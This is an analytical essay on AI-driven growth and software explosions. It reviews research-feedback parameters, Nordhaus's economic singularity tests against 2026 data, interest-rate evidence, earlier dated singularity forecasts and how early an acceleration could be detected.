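The λ in GATE is low partly because spending more does not quickly produce more good researchers. A company can copy an AI researcher, and the second copy is as good as the first, so the right λ for AI is probably closer to 0.4 than to 0.14. But copies of one model may share the same habits and blind spots, so many of them could try the same idea, which would lower λ. AI could also reduce β by making past knowledge easier to use, as in Almeida and colleagues' third model.

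Computing power could also become less of a limit as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at drawing conclusions from small experiments. If a laboratory could learn as much from a test at a thousandth of frontier scale as from one at full scale, it could run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. The *TasteVal* results are early evidence of a change in that direction. As long as such gains continue, a σ estimated from earlier years would overstate the bottleneck.

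Some parameters had no past values to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* introduces one, written μ, for the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks when AI technology improves by 1%. In OpenAI's record, the share of tasks that agents failed to finish alone fell from 77% to 54% over seven months. If the technology improved at a rate of threefold a year during that time, a first guess for μ is about 0.55. This estimate is weak because it relies on seven months of data from one company, but no older data set could have provided one.

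Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Most of the estimates above lack this information, and having it would narrow the range of values for current research. But the forecasts depend on the values after AI takes over the research, which these reports would not settle.

### What a sensitivity test can find

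A sensitivity test measures how a model's results change when its parameters change. It can show which parameters need to be measured better and where a small error would reverse a conclusion. For example, Davidson and colleagues' threshold barely moves when β for chips changes by a factor of almost three, but the long-run growth rate in Jones and Tonetti's March version falls by almost half when β rises from 3 to 3.1. The results are misleading if the test changes λ and β separately when the data determine only their ratio.

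Fort and colleagues point out that the idea production function can always fit the past if β may differ for each period and industry. Past data then cannot show that the function is wrong, and a good fit is no evidence that it will hold in the future.

The same problem affects forecasts of an explosion in software. Ord's equation with a logarithm gives growth that accelerates forever without becoming infinite, and varying only the power in the usual equation never produces that result. Ord therefore argues that the forecast depends mostly on the choice of equation.

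Suppose AI takes over all software research when efficiency is tripling every year, and that λ is 1 and β is 0.8. The usual equation makes the growth rate of software proportional to its level raised to the power 0.2. A version with a logarithm makes the growth rate proportional to 1 + 0.2 × log(level). The two start with the same growth rate and acceleration. The table shows how many times faster software improves under each equation than it did at the start.

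| Years after full automation | Usual equation | Equation with a logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.65 |
| 4.1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 4.6 | Infinite | 2.7 |
| 10 | No value | 9 |

The two equations differ by about 4% after the first year, which is too small a difference for any existing measurement to detect. METR's estimate of the current speed-up at Anthropic, for example, ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. Three years later, software progress is about to become infinite under one equation, while under the other it is two and a half times as fast as when AI took over.

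## What economic data show so far

We can't yet use figures from inside AI companies to distinguish the start of an explosion from a temporary speed-up. But an explosion in output would also have to appear in ordinary economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) derived seven tests for such an explosion from economic theory, applied them to American data and concluded that "the Singularity is not near". Nordhaus (2017) replaced two of the tests and reached the same conclusion, which he calls tentative in the version published in 2021. "Singularity" here means growth above 20% a year, slightly below the 30% that defines a growth explosion.

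### Why cheaper computing need not speed up growth

The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Nordhaus argues that this is because an economy also needs labour, energy and materials, so the effect of cheap computing depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between information and everything else. If σ is below 1, people spend a shrinking share of their money on information as it gets cheaper, and further improvements eventually make no difference. This is a form of the weak-links argument. If σ is above 1, information takes up a growing share of the economy, and overall growth rises towards the rapid growth rate of information.

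Substitution can take place in what people buy or in how firms produce. In the first case, if computing gets 10% cheaper each year relative to other goods and σ is 1.25, the ratio of spending on computing to other spending rises by 2.5% a year. Computers made up about 2% of spending in 2000, so their share should have reached 2.6% a decade later, which Nordhaus says is almost exactly what happened. At that rate, they would need about 155 years to reach half of all spending. Even then, consumption could never grow faster than the output of the computing sector. In his 2015 draft, Nordhaus treated shifts in consumer spending as a possible route to a singularity, but in the 2017 revision he accepts that only substitution in production can make growth rise without limit.

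In Nordhaus's model of production, firms combine information capital, such as computers and software, with a second input that stands for everything else and that Nordhaus calls labour. Growth is a weighted average:

growth of output = s × (growth of effective information capital) + (1 − s) × (growth of labour)

Here s is the share of income that goes to information capital. The effective quantity of this capital grows as firms buy more of it and as each unit improves. If σ is above 1, s rises towards 100%. Output then pays for more information capital, which produces more output, so growth accelerates forever (a Type I explosion).

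Nordhaus simulates an economy with constant labour, a σ of 1.25 and computing that improves by 10% a year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then rises sharply after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. Workers' share of income keeps falling, but output rises so fast that by year 80 wages are growing by 200% a year. Robin Hanson points out in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* that all this happens with a constant rate of innovation.

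### Nordhaus's seven tests

The model implies that several statistics should move in a particular direction long before growth explodes. The table gives the 2015 results.

| Statistic | What should happen before an explosion | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Growth keeps rising | TFP growth averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 |
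| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | Fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, but only 0.5% a year in 2000–2012 |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises faster and faster | Fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 |
| Wages in private business | Growth speeds up | Growth slowed from 2.6% a year in the 1990s to 1.5% after 2000 |
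| Consumer spending | Shifts towards the goods that get cheaper fastest | Shifted slightly away from them |

Only capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital moved in the direction expected before a growth explosion, and both moved slowly. If capital's share of income keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it will reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to make up 80% of all capital, or about 137 years if the growth in the table continues.

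For the spending test, Nordhaus compared prices and spending across up to 90 categories of consumer goods since 1929. Households mostly spent a smaller share of their budgets on the goods whose prices fell fastest, which on its own slowed consumption growth by at most 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology showed no consistent pattern. The price of information equipment fell 21% a year and its share of spending grew, but the price of video equipment fell 11% a year and its share shrank.

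Nordhaus's 2017 revision replaced the tests of capital prices and wages with a direct test of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and a test of whether official statistics miss a productivity boom. Nordhaus found that σ is close to 1, but the data can't show whether it is above or below 1. Gechert and colleagues later calculated a σ of 0.3, which would make the test result clearly negative instead of ambiguous.

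Nordhaus argued in 2015 that mismeasurement of information technology hides little productivity growth, because businesses buy 77% of the technology and any unmeasured improvement in it would still appear in their measured output. The paper estimates that even a large error in measuring what consumers buy would hide only 0.025 percentage points of growth a year, and that free internet services would hide another 0.04. Both estimates contain arithmetic mistakes. Consumer purchases of information technology come to 2.5% of GDP, and an error of 10% a year on that is 0.25 points, not 0.025. The paper's assumptions about time spent online give a value of about $400 billion a year, not $135 billion, which raises the second estimate to about 0.1. The corrected total is roughly a third of a percentage point a year, which is large compared with productivity growth of 1.3% but far too small to hide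 a growth explosion.

The test based on capital per unit of output is logically flawed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly tracker that updates Nordhaus's work, leaves out this test because better machines would eventually produce more per unit of capital, which lowers the ratio. Nordhaus's own equations support this, since output is proportional to effective capital close to the explosion. The ratio therefore stops rising even when statisticians adjust fully for quality, and it falls if they don't adjust.

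### Productivity, wages and the capital share in 2026

American productivity growth has picked up since Nordhaus wrote, but only to about its long-run average. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in businesses outside farming has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% a year since 1947.

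In the latest quarter, July to September, productivity rose at an annualised rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. But one quarter is a poor guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate for the quarter, reported a month earlier in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was only 3.6%. The full-year figure was revised much less, from 2.1% in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the same year.

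Output per hour also rises when firms give workers more equipment or use what they have more intensively. Total factor productivity (TFP) excludes the first effect, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that also excludes the second. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that this measure grew by 0.07% over the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. Quarterly TFP figures are noisy too, but this one does not support the idea that AI has already made the economy much more efficient.

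The timing also makes AI an unlikely main cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread and that most firms still use AI little or not at all. The economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, gives AI slightly more credit. He suggests in an interview with Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019.

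Furman divides firms into three groups. Some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI. Most have barely adopted it, and perhaps 10% have already made large gains. On this account, productivity could rise considerably as other firms catch up, even if AI stopped improving. Furman still expects growth of about 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%, rather than the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

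Capital's share of income has continued to rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour's share at 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47.3% for everything else. This hardly changes Nordhaus's forecast. At its post-2000 pace, capital's share would still reach 80% around the end of the century. To reach 80% within ten years, it would have to rise by 3.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times as fast.

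Part of the rise may reflect the cost of replacing worn-out equipment rather than a gain for the owners of capital. This measure of capital income includes that cost, and AI chips become obsolete quickly. A firm that has to replace its chips every few years needs a larger share of its revenue just to maintain its capacity.

Wage data show no sign of an explosion. Hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation over the past year, while in Nordhaus's simulation wages grow much faster as an explosion nears. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Nordhaus adjusted wages for the prices of what firms produce instead of consumer prices.

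### Signs of change in information capital

The clearest change since 2015 is the recovery of computers and other information equipment, whose share of all business equipment is back to its early-2000s level, according to the Stanford tracker. They had declined relative to other capital between 1990 and 2012, which surprised Nordhaus. Software and research have continued to grow as a share of business capital.

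Nordhaus expected capital goods to get cheaper at an accelerating rate, but Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has made memory chips and other inputs more expensive, and software prices have risen too. A shortage can raise the price of a chip even while the cost of each operation falls. But information capital can become cheap and abundant across the economy only if the factories that make it expand faster than demand.

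AI computing capacity is growing rapidly. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), it estimates that the total capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and expects that pace to slow. Both estimates measure computing, which has grown quickly for decades. Nordhaus holds that this growth matters only to the extent that computing's share of spending and income rises with it.

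Carollo and colleagues provide some early evidence on this, finding that companies that produce AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. If σ were above 1, we would expect their share to rise as AI gets cheaper. But the share also rises when any useful new product spreads, so a few years of rising revenue aren't enough to determine σ.

The Stanford tracker also includes a measure that comes closer to testing whether machines can build machines. It follows a dollar spent on electronics through the whole supply chain and measures how much goes to capital rather than workers. If factories could make chips and robots without people, that share would approach 100%. It has been flat or slightly falling, so the industry that supplies AI with hardware depends on human labour about as much as before.

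The tracker rated 12 indicators in July 2026 and found "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six were neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity. Four gave mild evidence of transformation, including electricity generation, which was growing slightly faster than usual. The other two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, gave strong evidence.

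For each indicator, the tracker estimates a trend from data up to 2019, holds it flat at its 2010 level and simulates how far the indicator might then move by chance. It rates an indicator "strong" if the actual figure is above 95% of the simulations. A share that has risen steadily for decades can therefore be rated strong just by continuing to rise, and both of the strong indicators are continuing old trends. The method detects departures from a stable economy well, but it can't show that an old trend has sped up. Phil Trammell, one of the researchers behind the tracker, wrote in an earlier version that there was still little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

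### Whether a building boom counts

AI's most visible effect on the economy is construction. In early 2021, American investment was about $144 billion a year in computers and about $10 billion in data-centre construction, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts the total for these two categories plus communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, by late 2026. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the buildout will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would make it larger relative to the economy than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms.

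Furman estimates that all this building has so far raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The estimate comes from FRB/US, a 284-equation model that the Federal Reserve uses for forecasts. Furman runs it with and without the above-trend spending on data centres, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. About three quarters of that spending went on imports. Imported chips raise investment and imports by the same amount, so they add nothing to GDP when they arrive. The rest, which was spent domestically, is about 0.3% of GDP, close to the model's estimate.

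Rising share prices at AI companies have made people wealthier and more willing to spend, and including this effect doubles the estimated gain to 0.6%. The estimate depends on one model and leaves out any benefit from using the data centres. Furman sees signs of such benefits but calls them "debatable and not large".

A year earlier, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a much larger claim. Furman had calculated that American growth in the first half of 2025 would have almost vanished without investment in data centres and information technology. His calculation removes that spending and leaves everything else unchanged. In the newer simulation, imports fall along with investment, and other parts of the economy adjust. With fewer data centres, for example, interest rates would have been lower and people might have built more houses. Private investment outside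 computing and data centres has in fact fallen, from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

In Nordhaus's framework, a building boom counts as evidence only if the new capital then earns a growing share of income. Information capital's share of all capital can wrongly suggest an explosion, because statisticians value data centres at what they would cost to build, whether or not anyone uses them profitably. Information equipment's share of business equipment was last at its present level around the dot-com boom, and no growth explosion followed. Productivity and capital's share of income are better guides because they depend on what the equipment produces.

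The boom could also end before the benefits arrive. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) warns that productivity may have to nearly triple for the industry's trillion-dollar investment to pay off. If investment in data centres fell back and AI shares lost their gains, Furman's simulation suggests that American growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year. Even in this boom, America's AI spending, at 2.5% of GDP, is only about a tenth of the share that the planner in GATE spends.

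### What interest rates imply

Statistics on output and income describe the recent past, whereas financial markets reflect what investors expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that if investors expected AI to cause explosive growth or human extinction, lenders would demand much higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. The same is true of people who expect AI to kill everyone, because their savings would then be worthless.

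Economists usually write the first part of this argument as

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to someone who is getting richer. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 30% in five years' time, the ten-year rate would be 17%.

In their original post, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. This reasoning works well against the claim that transformative AI is nearly certain in that period, but much less well against the claim that there is a moderate chance of it. The next table applies the same formula to cases where investors think growth may jump to 30% after five years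 but aren't certain it will.

| Probability of the jump | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17% |

A small probability of explosive growth has a limited effect on interest rates, because a bond can lose no more than its whole value in the explosive case. A 10% probability raises the ten-year rate by about one percentage point at most, even if γ is very high. Government borrowing or a change in monetary policy can easily move rates that much. Ordinary interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think an explosion is likely within ten years, but they could be compatible with a 10% chance of one.

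A later paper, Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), examined American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard theory, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. If each new model brought an explosion closer, the theory would predict a rise in yields instead. Few major models came out in those two years, and other news can affect yields over several weeks, so the direction of the response is uncertain. But the result doesn't support the idea that investors were starting to price in explosive growth.

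Real interest rates have since become somewhat more suggestive of faster growth. The Stanford tracker, which uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds, changed its rating from neutral to mild evidence in mid-2026. That rating means the yield is above at least 80% of the simulated values, but it is not decisively outside its historical range, according to the tracker. The building boom itself could explain part of the high yield. Furman points out that the boom adds demand when the economy is already at full employment and inflation is above target, so the Federal Reserve has to keep rates higher. That would happen even if nobody expected growth above 3%.

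The link between growth and interest rates also has weak points. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents the objection that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mainly brings new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may want to save to afford them. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may also save more, even if they expect the economy to boom. Both effects would hold interest rates down before a growth explosion.

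Nordhaus's paper claims instead that real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates, but this contradicts its own equations. In the explosive case, each unit of capital produces more every year, so the return on capital rises and lenders can charge higher interest. The equations therefore support Chow and colleagues on this point.

### If the acceleration begins in research

An explosion could be close even if all of these indicators look ordinary today. The argument is that if AI takes over research, growth will speed up for a reason that has never operated before, so past statistics wouldn't show it. Nordhaus's tests can't rule this out, because they test for an explosion driven by steady innovation and gradual substitution.

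Nordhaus considered growth driven by research but set it aside because productivity had not accelerated and because the theory required research to have no diminishing returns. The productivity record doesn't answer the objection, since human researchers produced all of the growth in it. The requirement is out of date, because growth can explode in the model by Davidson and colleagues even with diminishing returns.

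In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus comes close to accepting the point. He describes automation as a race in which machines take over old tasks while innovation creates new ones for people. He writes that automation would win if superintelligent machines also did the work of automating tasks.

Nordhaus's growth equation can also produce an explosion much sooner than the paper's extrapolations suggest. The forecast of a century assumes information capital will keep growing at its past pace, but AI capacity is growing far faster. Suppose AI computing now earns 0.5% of American income, or about $170 billion a year. If its capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, it adds about 0.8 percentage points to growth. To produce 30% growth on its own, it would have to earn 17% of income rather than 80%. The table shows how long that would take if labour stays constant. If capacity only doubles each year, the share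 has to reach 38%.

| Growth of AI capacity | σ = 1.1 | σ = 1.25 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year | 76 years | 35 years | 14 years |
| 4.6-fold each year | 27 years | 12 years | 5 years |

If σ is below 1, AI's share of income shrinks as capacity grows, and this kind of explosion never comes. With σ at 2, the explosion could be imminent, but only if capacity kept growing at nearly its recent pace. Growing 4.6-fold a year for five years would multiply capacity about 2,000 times, and Epoch AI expects slower growth. Better software, most likely from automated research, could make up for some of the slowdown in hardware.

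Even on the fastest path in the table, AI's share of income has to rise from 0.5% to 17% before growth reaches 30%. Halfway through the five years, AI's share would be about 3%, and AI would be adding nearly five percentage points to annual growth, which would almost certainly show up in official statistics. AI's share of income is therefore a better statistic to watch than capital's overall share, though no official series measures it yet. A change of a few percentage points in capital's share would be hard to distinguish from its long-running trend.

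The exception is an explosion driven by AI's discoveries rather than by the work AI is paid to do. If AI systems invented better materials or manufacturing methods that any firm could copy, productivity would rise throughout the economy while AI's own share of income stayed small. Nordhaus's model leaves out this possibility. Such an explosion would first appear as faster growth in TFP, the statistic that has changed least so far.

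## Whether an explosion could be seen coming, and how past dated forecasts fared

Official statistics might reveal an explosion only once it was well under way, so any earlier warning has to come from a forecast. People have made such forecasts since at least 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot predicted in *Science* that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has just passed.

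### The singularity due on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve to them:

population = 179 billion / (years left until the singularity)^0.99

This is the blow-up equation again, applied to population, with a feedback strength (Φ) of 2.01. The model assumes that people who can communicate also cooperate, so a larger population copes better with its environment and grows faster. The curve typically missed population estimates by about 7%. The best fit put the singularity at 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years.

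The curve held up for a surprisingly long time. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. It fell behind around 2000. The curve gives 96 billion people for the start of 2025, but the actual population was about 8.2 billion.

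The growth rate had fallen below the curve much earlier. On the curve, population should have grown by 3.1% in 1995, but Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, puts actual growth that year at 1.4%. Total population still looked right because it reflected decades of earlier growth, so anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was doing well after it had already failed.

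The prediction failed because richer families had fewer children, so higher output no longer led to faster population growth. Von Foerster and colleagues had made the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years, and they wanted governments to bring the average family down to little more than two children. Birth rates then fell a long way, mostly without the government control they had in mind.

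The date was also less certain than its margin of error suggested. *End of the world in 2026?*, which compares the curve with later data, finds that the fit is still reasonable with a singularity around 2100 if the exponent is 1.17 instead of 0.99. The margin of five and a half years allowed for scatter in the data, but not for the possibility that the equation would stop applying.

The same risk affects forecasts about AI, in both directions. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that slower population growth would keep the economy from accelerating as it once did, but that this might change if machines can substitute for human labour. A forecaster therefore has to find out whether output is turning into more research capacity, which can't be determined from a curve fitted to past output.

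### Two forecasts in one week

Robin Hanson published two forecasts of much faster growth in the first week of June 1998. They were about a hundred years apart.

The later date comes from a model of saving. Growth depends on the share of capital that people use to make more capital, adjusted for the benefits that investors don't capture. As that share nears 100%, growth rises sharply. Hanson estimated that the share was 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. A straight line through these figures reaches 100% around 2155, which matches Hanson's "roughly another century and a half". Hanson doubted that any single technology could bring the date much closer, because it would have to improve the worst investment that anyone in the world still makes, not just the best ones.

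The earlier date comes from a different reading of history. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) describes two million years of world output as three periods of steady growth (hunting, farming and industry). Each multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the pattern holds, a period of faster growth will follow industry. In his announcement of the work, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson says this may happen within about 50 years, and that the economy would then take between one month and four years to double.

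Hanson assumed that the industrial economy was about a century old and doubled every 15 years. At that rate, it would take about 123 years to grow 300-fold, which puts the next transition in the early 2020s. World output has since grown more slowly, at about 3% a year, which alone moves the date to about 2035.

Hanson's forecast hasn't failed yet, since the 50 years run until 2048. But it is based on only two earlier transitions, and it is vague about how fast the economy would grow after the next one. Doubling every four years means growth of 19% a year, which is below the threshold for a growth explosion, whereas doubling every month means growing 4,096-fold in a year. The claim in the full paper's abstract is weaker than the one in the announcement: the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

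### Roodman's 2047

David Roodman fitted a single accelerating process to world output since at least 10,000 BC, rather than fitting separate periods. In his model, higher output leads to faster growth and random shocks push output up or down, so the model gives a probability for each possible future. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) found an explosion essentially inevitable, with 2047 as the median year for infinite output. The version Roodman (2026) released in May gives the same year. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson, then a colleague, reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

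Roodman called the result implausible in 2020, but did not think this was reason enough to reject the method. He suggested that a model with more than one variable might better reproduce some developments, including the stable growth of recent decades. He also found that if the model includes natural resources, output no longer becomes infinite, and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, which is more defensible than the forecast of 2047.

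Davidson explains why the recent record should count for more. Semi-endogenous growth models can explain why growth hasn't risen since 1880, because around then higher output stopped producing more people. Roodman's model has output as its only variable, so it can't represent the end of that link. Von Foerster and colleagues' model had the same problem.

Roodman's model also fits the data more closely than it should. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, but only a fifth would if the model described the randomness correctly. The historical record is smoother than the model predicts. One possible reason is that scholars filled gaps in the ancient record with smooth curves.

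### Can ancient data tell a curve from a few jumps?

Hanson's jumps and Roodman's curve differ on whether an explosion could be seen coming. On Roodman's curve, growth speeds up gradually, and the date can be calculated from how far it has already accelerated. If growth comes in jumps, a long steady period can end with little warning, and the only guide to the date is how long earlier periods lasted.

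The data are too poor to settle the matter. Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* criticises reading a smooth acceleration into ancient estimates, many of which are little more than guesses. Typical estimates put the population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, which implies that population growth rose from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. But the figure for the year 1 is so uncertain that it could be too low by a third. If there were really 255 million people then, growth fell from 0.042% to 0.034%.

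Roodman reasonably replied that critics should state their alternative as precisely as the model they reject, because any curve fits if one doesn't specify how large the errors may be. But Roodman also conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than informal argument. If so, the historical record can support the claim that growth has sped up enormously over ten thousand years, but we can't use it to predict the year of an explosion.

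### What growth figures show before an explosion

Better data would not solve the problem, because an accelerating economy looks ordinary for most of its life. If Φ is 2 and growth starts at 2% a year, output becomes infinite after 50 years:

| Year | Growth rate | Output compared with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 2% higher |
| 25 | 4% | 21% higher |
| 40 | 10% | 2.2 times as high |
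| 46.7 | 30% | 5.9 times as high |

After ten years, the economy is only about one year of normal growth ahead of its old trend, and a single recession could hide that. Suppose annual growth varies randomly by about 1.5 percentage points around its trend. Even someone who knew that the old trend was exactly 2% would need about 20 years of data before average growth was too high to put down to chance (at the usual 5% error rate). By then, underlying growth would be 3.3%.

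An imminent explosion would be detectable sooner but would leave less time afterward. If Φ is 4 and growth starts at 3%, growth passes 30% after ten years. The same test would need a little over five years to detect the explosion, leaving less than five before growth passes 30%.

Even then, the test would show only that growth had risen, not that it would keep rising. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double since the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years and the next took 600. By the 20th century, doublings took 40, then 20, then 15 years, the last of these ending in 1975. With Φ at 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so someone who expected this in 1975 would have predicted infinite output by 1990. Instead, the next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

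Some researchers hope for a clearer warning. If growth speeds up smoothly, world output should double within four years before it ever doubles within one. AI Impacts checked whether slower doublings have always come before faster ones and found two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC, though data that old can't establish much. The signal would also come late, since with Φ at 2 the four-year doubling ends four years before the singularity, and growth passes 30% a year about eight months later.

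### A singularity at a random date

Growth in software could be easier to track than growth in output, because AI companies can measure progress monthly. In October 2026, Li and colleagues worked out how early an observer could recognise a software explosion under nearly ideal conditions.

Their model keeps the usual research equation but has progress arrive in separate steps. Each improvement comes after a random wait and raises the quality of AI software by a fixed percentage, and better software makes the next wait shorter on average. In their example, λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of quality cuts the average wait to 76% of what it was. Whether software explodes still depends only on whether λ exceeds β, but randomness affects when it explodes.

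The date is fairly predictable if progress comes in many small steps, because good and bad luck cancel out. Dates vary more if it comes in a few big steps, because a single slow one can delay the explosion. The second column of the table gives the range that contains 90% of the dates. The last three columns show when an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth, with a 5% risk of error either way, and how much time would then remain on average before the explosion.

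| Gain from each improvement | Months until the singularity | Improvements the observer needs | Months this takes | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (doubling) | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If software improves in small steps, the observer knows whether an explosion is coming while most of the time before it remains. If each step doubles the quality of software, the observer finds out only when progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start and less than two months remain.

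Small steps help because the observer sees many more of them. Each improvement slightly speeds up the next, and the evidence of this grows with the cube of the number of improvements. If the steps are half as large, the observer needs about 1.6 times as many, but they arrive about twice as fast, so the observer can detect the speed-up roughly a fifth sooner.

A real observer would do worse than the one in the test, who sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the original pace and how much each step would speed things up. In the test, the acceleration also begins exactly when the observer starts watching. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that someone who didn't know the original pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If each step doubles software quality, that would leave about two weeks of warning. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no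 test with a fixed number of observations would work. However, the test uses only the timing of improvements, and someone inside an AI company would also know how much of the research was being done by machines.

Preparations that take a long time would have to begin before the evidence is available. Suppose a government needs twelve months to respond and wants a 95% chance of being ready in time. If progress comes in doublings, the government has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the example, the expected doubling time is 4.5 months at the outset, so the government would already be too late to have that chance.

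### Why the average date can be infinite

The table assumes that λ and β are known exactly. Nobody knows them well, and this uncertainty affects the date more than randomness does. If λ exceeds β by 0.39, the version without randomness reaches the singularity after 16.7 months, but if the difference is only 0.01, it takes 54 years. As the difference approaches zero, the wait grows without limit.

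Li and colleagues turn a published range for λ/β, from about 0.73 to 2.09, into a probability distribution, which implies a 74% chance that software explodes. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, even among cases where an explosion is certain, because a few extremely long waits outweigh all the short ones.

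Together, these figures give a 69% chance of a singularity within ten years, a 5–6% chance of a later one and a 26% chance of none. The same calculation produces both a median of 17 months and that 26% chance of none, so quoting either alone would mislead.

These results are not a forecast. The calculation starts with AI already doing all the research and software quality doubling every four and a half months. It assumes that improvements are independent and never make software worse, that λ and β stay constant, and that shortages of computing power or data have no effect. Li and colleagues also point out that the size of an "idea" has no direct real-world counterpart. If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, progress may come in large steps, and it would then belong in the less predictable half of the table.

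### Forecasts that leave AI as it is

Many forecasts of AI's effect on growth don't use a feedback model. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that forecasts published since ChatGPT's launch range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year over the next decade.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collected such forecasts and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about AI, and much less about economics. Many economists' forecasts assume no further progress in AI and estimate how existing systems will affect output once firms have adopted them.

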